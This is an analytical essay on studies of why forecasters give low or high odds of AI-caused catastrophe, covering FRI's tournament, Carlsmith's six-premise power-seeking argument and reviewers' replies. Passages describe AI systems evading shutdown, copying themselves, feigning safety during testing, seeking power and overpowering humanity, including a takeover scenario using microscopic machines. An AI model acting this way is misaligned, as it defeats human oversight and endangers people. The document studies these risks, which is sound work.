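# Why AI Risk Skeptics Give Low Estimates of Catastrophe: What the Studies Found

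## What it means for a belief to drive a low estimate

Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilization. Those who worry most expect AI systems to become far more capable than people and doubt that anyone will know how to control their goals. Others accept that such a catastrophe is possible but think it very unlikely this century. Since 2022, several research projects have tried to quantify the disagreement and find out which beliefs lead to low estimates.

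In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people to estimate the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The median answer was about 0.1% in one half of the group and 25% in the other.

Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. The other two were experts in a relevant field. All eleven had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in an earlier tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. The gap between the groups therefore partly reflects whom the organizers invited. Karger makes this point himself in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what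 superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), noting that the study put together two groups whose estimates were 250-fold apart, a much wider gap than the tournament had found.

"Skeptic" is a slightly misleading name. Several of the skeptics said they regard even a 1% risk as high, and superforecasters in general do not expect AI to be harmless. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 study, surveyed superforecasters and experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

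The low estimates are for existential catastrophe, which the 2023 study defines as either human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The collapse must begin before 2100 and keep the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million survivors, and would count only if their population or economy then stayed below those limits. For a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic's estimate rose to 1%.

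A good forecasting record does not settle who is right either. Most of the evidence for skill in this kind of forecasting comes from questions that resolve within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades.

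### One belief or several

A belief drives a low estimate if the person would give a much higher number without it. The 2023 study looked for such beliefs by identifying cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. The researchers ranked cruxes by expected change, meaning how far each answer would move the person's estimate, weighted by how likely the person thinks that answer is. A red flag is an event that would greatly alarm the person but that they think is very unlikely, so it can rank low as a crux.

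Skeptics in the study gave several reasons for their low estimates. They thought powerful AI would take longer to build than its developers expect, and longer still to spread through the economy, with robotics lagging behind. They said AI might remain a tool, with effects more like those of the internet than those of a rival species. They also expected dangers to become apparent early enough for people to react, and thought killing everyone would be hard even for a system that managed to kill a great many people.

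These four reasons could all depend on a single belief. Suppose someone is confident that AI will not surpass people in every domain that matters until long after 2100. Then people have time to react, this century's systems are mostly tools, and no machine has the physical reach to hunt down the last survivors. A belief that several apparently separate arguments depend on is a shared premise. The reasoning of one skeptic, whom the report calls James, illustrates this. James would think quite differently about the risk if the question covered the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take a while to build such an AI, then a while for it to go wrong, then a long time to kill everybody. Another possible shared premise is that AI systems will not come to pursue aims of their own, since a system without aims gives people little to react to and has no reason to kill anyone.

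The rival hypothesis is that the reasons are separate, so a skeptic who gave up any one of them would still give a low estimate. A skeptic might come to accept that vastly superhuman AI will arrive in the 2030s and still see no reason why it would want people dead. If later persuaded that it would, the same skeptic might still think that governments would shut the system down or that scattered populations would survive.

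If a skeptic's reasons for a low estimate share a premise, one discovery that undermines it could raise the estimate a hundredfold. If the reasons are separate, the same discovery would remove only one of them, so a critic who refutes the argument about slow progress should not expect the estimate to rise much.

### Multiplying the steps

Many skeptics presented their case as a conjunctive argument, which holds that an outcome is unlikely because many steps must all occur. Three of the eleven named it as their main disagreement with the other side. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi said that the skeptic lists the events that extinction requires, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning, because it assumes humanity survives unless all of those events occur. Concerned participants tended instead to list the things that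 must go right for humanity to survive, multiply their probabilities, and get a low chance of survival. So we can't tell who is right from the form of the argument. The result also depends heavily on how the steps relate to one another.

Here is a constructed example, with invented numbers that come from no study. A catastrophe requires four steps, and each has an 18% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is

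0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.00105,

or about 0.1%, the median skeptic's figure.

Now add a common factor, say that AI capability grows explosively at some point this century. Give that factor a 10% chance. If it holds, each step has a 90% chance. If it does not, each step has a 10% chance, and in either case the steps are otherwise independent. The chance of any single step has not changed:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18.

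The chance of all four has changed a great deal:

0.10 × 0.90⁴ + 0.90 × 0.10⁴ ≈ 0.0657,

or about 6.6%, more than sixty times the earlier answer. Nearly all of it comes from the one world in ten where the common factor holds. A forecaster who judged every step correctly at 18% and then multiplied would have missed almost the whole risk.

Multiplying is still correct when the steps depend on each other, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. In the example with the common factor, the correct conditional probabilities are 18% for the first step, 50% for the second given the first, then 82% and 89%. Their product is 6.6%, which is the correct overall probability. The probabilities rise because each step that occurs is evidence that the common factor holds. Pointing out that the steps are correlated therefore doesn't refute a conjunctive argument unless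 the person making it gave 18% for all four steps without supposing that the earlier ones had happened. Teshi's formula contains no conditional probabilities, but it is an opponent's shorthand, and at least one skeptic, Gus, explicitly described the steps as conditional.

Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. If an early step frightens governments into acting, the later steps become less likely, and multiplying the unconditional probabilities overstates the risk. Skeptics who expect people to react in time have this effect in mind.

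The total alone doesn't show which structure a person has in mind. Suppose one skeptic believes in four independent steps at 18% each, which gives an estimate of 0.1%. If this skeptic learns that one of the steps is certain to happen, the estimate rises to about 0.6%. Suppose another skeptic believes in the common factor but gives it only a 0.14% chance, and keeps the 90% and 10% figures for the steps. This skeptic's estimate is also 0.1%, but it should rise to 66% if the skeptic learns that the factor holds.

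### How much a skeptic can expect to change

Skeptics expect their estimates to change only a little in the next few years. This is weak evidence of stubbornness, because such a small expected change is mostly what probability theory requires of anyone with a low estimate.

A coherent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The essay *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* calls this principle by its usual name, conservation of expected evidence. It holds because someone who says 10% today but expects, on average, to say 15% next year already has grounds for saying 15%.

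For a skeptic at 0.1%, this limits the chance of holding an estimate of 1% or more at some chosen later date. If that chance is q, the average future estimate is at least q × 1%, because estimates cannot fall below zero. The average must equal 0.1%, so q can be at most 10%, and it reaches 10% only if the estimate drops to zero in every other case. By the same arithmetic, the skeptic can give at most a 0.4% chance to ending up at 25%, the median concerned participant's starting estimate. The limit is much looser in the other direction. A concerned participant at 25% can consistently give up to about a 75% chance to ending up at 0.1%, because that person already thinks there is a 75% chance of no catastrophe.

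One of the cruxes illustrates this limit. It asks whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by 2030 that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. As Karger explains in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. For one person with these median estimates, the averaging rule implies a drop from 0.1% to about 0.09% if no group reaches that conclusion by 2030. Hardly anyone would notice such a small change, even though the person had reasoned correctly.

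So small expected updates are not in themselves a sign of stubbornness. But a skeptic who sees the METR finding and stays at 0.1% has broken a stated commitment. The rule also applies only to one person's beliefs over time, so it cannot explain why two groups who have read the same arguments still give such different estimates.

### Evidence that can separate the two hypotheses

Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to collect. In a survey at the end of the 2023 study, the skeptics' best arguments fell under six headings, from the number of things that would have to go wrong to the claim that 2100 is too soon. These may reflect fewer than six beliefs, since people can put one belief in several ways. The working paper *Why They Disagree* breaks arguments from debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Doing this can show that two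 arguments use the same premise, but not how much the speaker's estimate depends on it.

Premise-by-premise probabilities come closer to showing which belief drives a low estimate. The researcher splits the path to catastrophe into steps and asks for the chance of each, given the ones before. If someone gives one step 0.2% and three others 80%, the total is about 0.1%, and it is low almost entirely because of one belief. Someone who gives 18% at each of the four steps reaches about the same total, but no single belief accounts for it. The method relies on people assuming that the earlier steps have happened, which is hard when they find those steps far-fetched.

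**Conditional forecasts** ask what the estimate would be if a particular event occurred. If one belief drives a skeptic's low estimate, some question about that belief should raise the estimate greatly, though perhaps only if the answer is the one the skeptic thinks unlikely. Asking about several events at once would be more informative. If the steps are independent, each surprise multiplies the estimate by the same factor whether or not the others have happened. In the example with the common factor, the first surprise multiplies it by more than five, the second by two and the third by only 1.2. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations of events. They also caution that nobody knows whether people are accurate at conditional forecasts, and they had to drop thirteen answers, 2% of the total, as logically incoherent.

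**Clustering across people** can test whether a belief drives low estimates without relying on anyone's insight into their own reasoning. If a shared premise keeps estimates low, people who reject it should give higher ones, and answers to questions that depend on it should be correlated. The premise might not be about AI. Karger mentions that people's estimates of different risks were correlated in the earlier tournament, and suggests that some people may just think the world is more resilient than others do. In the 2023 study, participants disagreed about the cruxes even within their own camps, and the authors concluded that they were measuring many sets of views rather than two. With eleven people in each camp, only a very strong pattern would have shown up.

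Actual changes of mind should be the best evidence, because people can be wrong about what would move them. A few concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers had begun to pay attention, although the concerned group had often predicted that policy would matter little to them. But large changes are rare, and their absence has more than one explanation. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in the tournament had barely moved either side. They thought this was puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if the participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. This pattern is not unique to AI. The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change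 their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collects the experiences of scholars who have tried such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either.

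## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

All eleven skeptics in the 2023 study had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran online from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological risks.

The experts and superforecasters both volunteered, so neither group was a random sample. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that the organizers wrote to labs, think tanks and their own contacts, that about 500 people applied, and that research assistants judged who counted as an expert. He concedes that some of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risk, and that they may have been younger than the people usually called experts. Three superforecasters told Karger they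 wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

Participants first gave estimates privately. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Everyone answered questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They wrote more than five million words explaining their answers.

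Rewarding accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because few people care about a bonus they won't live to collect. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The organizers paid cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful, and set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what superforecasters and experts will say. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-run questions as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. Whether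 this works for questions about 2100 is unknown. The medians that people usually quote are of the participants' own beliefs, which the organizers did not reward for accuracy.

### The estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Both differ from "existential catastrophe" in the 2023 study, a term that also covers a permanent collapse.

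The medians below come from Karger's interview and the institute's analysis of the AI forecasts, co-written with Rose Hadshar. For AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
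| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The gap on AI extinction is about six times as big as the gap on nuclear extinction in percentage points but hardly bigger as a ratio, although the tournament had only about ten nuclear experts. The agreement on asteroids, where both groups used a base rate from the historical record, suggests that experts don't just give higher numbers for everything.

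The comparison with pandemics is less complete. The institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so it asked about catastrophic pathogens in a survey after the tournament. Superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and natural ones 1%. Their extinction figures for the two add up to about 0.012%, far below their figure for AI. In "The Extinction Tournament", on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that experts gave 8% and superforecasters 4% on a separate question about natural plagues, which had a lower threshold. The two groups disagreed much less than they did about AI, again on a subject with centuries of data.

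Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth of experts on this measure, the median estimate for AI extinction was 0.24%, close to the superforecasters' figure, but this group had only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better at this task because they were good at predicting each other, which may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members talk a lot.

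### Similar forecasts of AI progress

Karger and colleagues found that months of argument changed little. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on this convergence because news about AI safety during those months could have caused it, and because many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. According to Alexander, the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they mostly didn't want to change their minds.

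Participants who disagreed about AI risk by 2100 mostly agreed about the next few years. The organizers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median short-run forecasts hardly differed. The tournament report, in a passage that Alexander quotes, found little or no difference on three questions about AI benchmark scores in 2030. There were exceptions, such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024, which experts put at about $65 million and superforecasters at about $35 million. But Karger did not think answers to that question were related to beliefs about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

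The two groups' forecasts were fairly close even on longer-run capabilities. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. Experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050.

Apart from the risk questions, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the economy. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The two groups therefore expected AI to have very different effects, even though they expected broadly similar capabilities. Karger suggests that the superforecasters imagined society absorbing AI gradually and under regulation. That belief could explain both their low growth forecasts and their low risk forecasts. But these figures are group medians,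 so they don't show whether the superforecasters who expected slow growth also gave the lowest risk estimates.

### Reasons for low estimates

Each team summarized its members' arguments in writing, and Hadshar sorted these arguments by subject. The summaries don't distinguish superforecasters' arguments from experts', so some of the arguments for low estimates may have come from experts.

Some teams doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. They wrote that scaling up current methods might not be enough, that it is hard to predict when a breakthrough will come, and that AI enthusiasts have long been too optimistic. One team expected hostile states, hackers and criminals to slow progress by attacking AI systems.

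Skeptics also argued that even if the AI arrived, it might not attack people, or people might not let it. An AI might have no ill intent, or might look for resources in space. Researchers were paying more attention to safety, and future AI systems might help them. People might see the danger and refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems, or governments might regulate it well.

One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes that have no contact with the rest of the world. A third team argued that an AI would have no reason to exterminate such people because, like raccoons, they would pose little threat to it. The world's armed forces would also presumably fight back.

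This argument about remote survivors explains less of the disagreement than its popularity suggests. It gives a reason to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but the experts thought so too. The superforecasters' median for extinction is 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25%, though these ratios of medians may not match any individual's view. Most of the gap between the groups already appears in their forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and whether remote tribes would survive doesn't affect those forecasts.

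Doubts about timing would explain the gap better if superforecasters gave much higher estimates when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was coming. The institute's survey after the tournament tested this by asking people to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor or had transformed the world just as deeply. Under that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from the 0.225% the same people gave during the tournament. Experts' estimates rose from 2% to 6%.

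Hadshar's analysis reports this as superforecasters more than quadrupling their estimate of AI extinction risk, but the evidence is weaker than that sounds because the survey question, as quoted in the analysis, did not specify AI as the cause of extinction. In the tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, with no assumption about AGI. Some of the rise may therefore come from the change of wording. If so, the true effect of assuming AGI was even smaller, and it is harder to attribute the low estimates to a belief that AGI is far away. Even at face value, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 gave lower estimates than experts who made no such assumption. Extending the deadline to 2200 raised the superforecasters' figure to 3%, so some of them seemed to think 2100 was too early for the worst outcomes.

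### How literally to read 0.38%

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities. As an illustration, Karger cites being killed by lightning, which has a probability of about one in 300,000. The median estimates dropped to one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and one in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

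The first of these changes is a factor of 600,000, and nobody had offered any new argument about AI.

The median answer of one in 30 million does not establish that people believed this all along. In a follow-up that removed the lowest examples from the list, several people picked the lowest number left. They may have been anchoring on the numbers they were shown, or they may have been using the list to say "extremely unlikely". People who answer 2% could also mean "extremely unlikely", since they may rarely have to tell a 2% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

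As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. The effect is probably smaller for people who forecast as a hobby, and the tournament provides some evidence for this. Superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were willing to give numbers far lower than their 0.38% for 2100. The question format also can't easily explain the gap between superforecasters and experts, since both groups answered the same questions in the same format.

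The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by AI is not reliable to the second decimal place. The 78 superforecasters who answered the later survey had a tournament median of 0.225%, so leaving out about ten people is enough to cut the figure by 40%. It is reasonable to conclude from 0.38% that the typical superforecaster thought extinction by AI was very unlikely, though much more likely than extinction by asteroid, and several times less likely than AI experts thought. The figure has not been shown to be precise enough for a cost-benefit calculation that depends on whether the risk is 0.4% or 0.04%.

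### Complaints about the debate

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the tournament hadn't properly considered the case for AI risk. In an account quoted by Alexander, McCluskey says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The discussion had to cover 59 questions, and the organizers wanted people to work on at least 15 of them. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few key disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

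McCluskey says that many superforecasters took recent progress for another round of hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the problem began to look solvable. He guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful AI will be this century. This is hard to reconcile with the similar forecasts of AI progress, unless the superforecasters expected high benchmark scores from systems that would remain narrow tools.

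A participant from the other side made a similar complaint in a comment on Astral Codex Ten. The participant said that most of the AI-concerned camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning, and that the tournament wasn't designed for exploring particular disagreements in depth.

Alexander considered whether bad incentives, incompetence or the tournament's date could explain away the result, and concluded that the disagreement was real. He lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He did not lower it further, partly because the skeptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, did not impress him.

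Karger replies that critics can accuse any study of too little engagement, and that no earlier study had got such people to spend as much time. But he followed the discussions as they happened, and admits that some resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." He would now ask fewer questions and give the arguments more structure. Karger says the complaint about engagement helped prompt the next study, a collaboration in April and May 2023 in which he and his colleagues dropped the other risks and had both sides argue about AI for eight weeks. Alexander's post came out in July 2023, too late to influence that study, but the complaint was older than the post.

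## Superforecasters on each premise of the power-seeking argument

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the probability of extinction as a whole. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected superforecasters' probabilities for each premise of the argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith had divided the path to catastrophe into six premises and given his own probability for each.

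### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was worried about AI systems that seek power. An agent can pursue almost any goal better with more money, computers or influence, and can't pursue any goal once someone switches it off. Agents with very different goals might therefore all try to gain power and keep it, a hypothesis known as instrumental convergence. He contrasted such systems with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

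Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and every premise has a deadline of 2070.

1. Timelines (65%). It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The systems also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.
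2. Incentives (80%). There are strong incentives to build APS systems.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%). Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
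5. Disempowerment (40%). The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%). This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

This 5% is not comparable with the tournament's figures for extinction. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilization, which could happen without anyone dying. His argument also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and it covers a period that ends thirty years before the tournament's deadline.

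He took the Timelines figure from his own forecast of AI progress and did not defend it in the report. On Incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but gave a 20% chance that collections of specialized systems would do the work instead. He went no higher than 40% on Alignment difficulty. He thought a fully aligned system would be very hard to build with methods like today's, because developers select systems for measurable behavior without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he thought a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, under the limits and monitoring people impose, and that testing should expose many bad systems before release, unless they successfully pretend to be safe.

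For High-impact failures, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, though he doubted that every developer would heed them. For Disempowerment, he saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control. He also thought that a world that had already failed at the earlier steps would be in a dire position.

Carlsmith was unsure of all these numbers. Using low and high probabilities for the premises, he got overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 it had risen above 10%.

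### What the superforecasters answered

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, reviewed the report. They first worked alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other's views and other superforecasters could add forecasts. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest answers. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, funded this review of his work and recommended a $231,000 contract for it.

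*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists the results beside Carlsmith's original numbers. The last two columns of this table are new calculations from those figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith's figure ÷ superforecasters' | Share of the gap (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
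| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 | 100% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 5 | |

The six ratios multiply to about 25. Because their logarithms add, each premise's share of that gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total. For Disempowerment, that is ln 8 ÷ ln 24.6, or 65%. A negative share means that the superforecasters gave the higher probability, which narrows the gap. The 25-fold gap is between the products of the two groups' premise probabilities. Their overall estimates differ only fivefold, and this discrepancy matters for judging the method.

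The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith did. Their medians for the first four premises multiply to about 10%, against his 14%, so the two estimates of the chance that misaligned AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 are similar. Including the next premise, Disempowerment, lowers Carlsmith's estimate to 5.4% and the superforecasters' to 0.5%.

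### Capability or control

On these figures, doubts about AI progress explain none of the gap. If the superforecasters were certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and kept their other answers, the product would rise from 0.21% to 0.26%. If they were also certain of Incentives and Alignment difficulty, it would rise only to 0.5%. Changing only their Disempowerment answer, from 5% to Carlsmith's 40%, would raise the product from 0.21% to 1.7%.

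Most of the gap is about control, or whether people can prevent or contain the damage once dangerous systems exist. High-impact failures and Disempowerment make up 95% of the gap. Agency seems to matter less, since the superforecasters gave a 90% chance of strong incentives to build systems that plan. But someone who doubts instrumental convergence could give a lower estimate for High-impact failures, which covers whether the systems will actually seek power.

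The Catastrophe premise is harder to interpret. Carlsmith considers it largely a question of philosophy or ethics, and was less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. In September 2022, nine people gave at least 95%, and eight gave 20% or less. When answers are this split, a few people can move the median a long way, and it fell from 76.5% in September to 40% in May. Some people in the low group may have read the question differently. One of them gave 0.1% for both Disempowerment and Catastrophe, which looks more like judging again that disempowerment won't happen than believing that permanent human powerlessness would almost certainly be fine.

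The finding about Disempowerment holds up better than the one about Catastrophe. With the September medians for the six premises (67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%), Disempowerment accounts for 62% of the gap with Carlsmith on the same log scale, and Catastrophe's share falls to 12%.

The individual forecasts also suggest that most of the 21 forecasters weren't relying on slow progress. Disempowerment was the lowest of the six answers, or tied for lowest, for at least twelve of them, while Timelines was lowest or tied for lowest for only two. Nine people gave Timelines 80% or more, and their overall estimates ranged from less than one in ten million to 15%. Believing that APS systems would arrive early was therefore not enough to produce a high estimate, though it may have been necessary, since the three highest clear overall estimates all came from this group.

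Beliefs about capability could still affect the later answers, because an APS system has to beat the best humans only at *some* important tasks. A forecaster could be 80% sure that one will exist by 2070 and still think it would be much too weak to overpower everyone. The superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined differently, only a 40% chance of existing by 2070. Carlsmith points out that this is compatible with 80% for APS systems, but wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap.

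The deadline may also have lowered the superforecasters' estimates. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200, compared with 1% for a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070, though the definitions and conditions differ. Some may have given Disempowerment a low probability because they expected the process to take longer than the question allowed. A forecaster who expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful only late in the century could therefore give a low answer, even though the question appears to be about control.

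### Two reviewers far apart

Open Philanthropy also asked researchers for reviews. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, put the overall risk at 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' product. His probabilities for the six premises were 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%. About 70% of his gap with Carlsmith, however, comes from Timelines and Alignment difficulty, the premises on which the superforecasters were less skeptical than Carlsmith. Garfinkel expected APS systems to take longer, doubted instrumental convergence as the report stated it, and thought it might be easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Persuading him that powerful AI was near would at most roughly triple his estimate, since his figure for Timelines could rise only from 30% to 100%.

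At the other extreme, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, put the probability of catastrophe at 77%. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses a shorter version of the argument, from the appendix to Carlsmith's report, with three premises: APS systems become feasible, aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would be tempted to deploy, and the misaligned ones disempower humanity catastrophically. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which he multiplied to get his estimate.

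More than half of that difference, on the log scale, again comes from whether deployed systems would disempower humanity. The feasibility of APS systems accounts for about a tenth. Soares thought the main obstacle to an AI overpowering humanity is the quality of its thinking. He thought a system that mastered protein folding could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then killed everyone at once, and that it could hire people over the internet to do the physical work. He also expected abilities to arrive in jumps, because an AI that is 90% of the way to a working design for such machines doesn't get 90% of their effect.

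In replies printed alongside the comments, Carlsmith questioned whether abilities must jump like that, since early aircraft flew badly and improved over many years. He also found it harder to describe an AI takeover without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking ability. If Soares is right, there might never be a separate trillion-dollar failure for people to learn from. The superforecasters' 5% makes more sense if AI systems get stronger gradually and people and other machines have a chance to resist them.

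The superforecasters' estimates changed Carlsmith's view only slightly. He didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people gave lower estimates than his. But he said the results had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view. If higher estimates would have made him more confident, conservation of expected evidence requires that lower ones make him less confident.

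### The objection to splitting

An estimate that splits an event into enough steps can make almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, calls this common error the multiple stage fallacy. One cause is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can't get more than 53% from six steps, and someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than 26%. Soares thought even his own 77% was a bit too low, probably in part because he hadn't fully allowed for this fallacy.

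Another cause is that forecasters struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, which can make them miss most of the risk when the steps share a common factor. This problem is likely to be worst for Disempowerment, where the forecaster must imagine a world that has built and deployed dangerous systems, failed to respond adequately to warnings, and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who instead pictures today's world and asks whether AI could take it over will give too low a number.

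A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted this, said that the product of his six probabilities was a lower bound on the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe, and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

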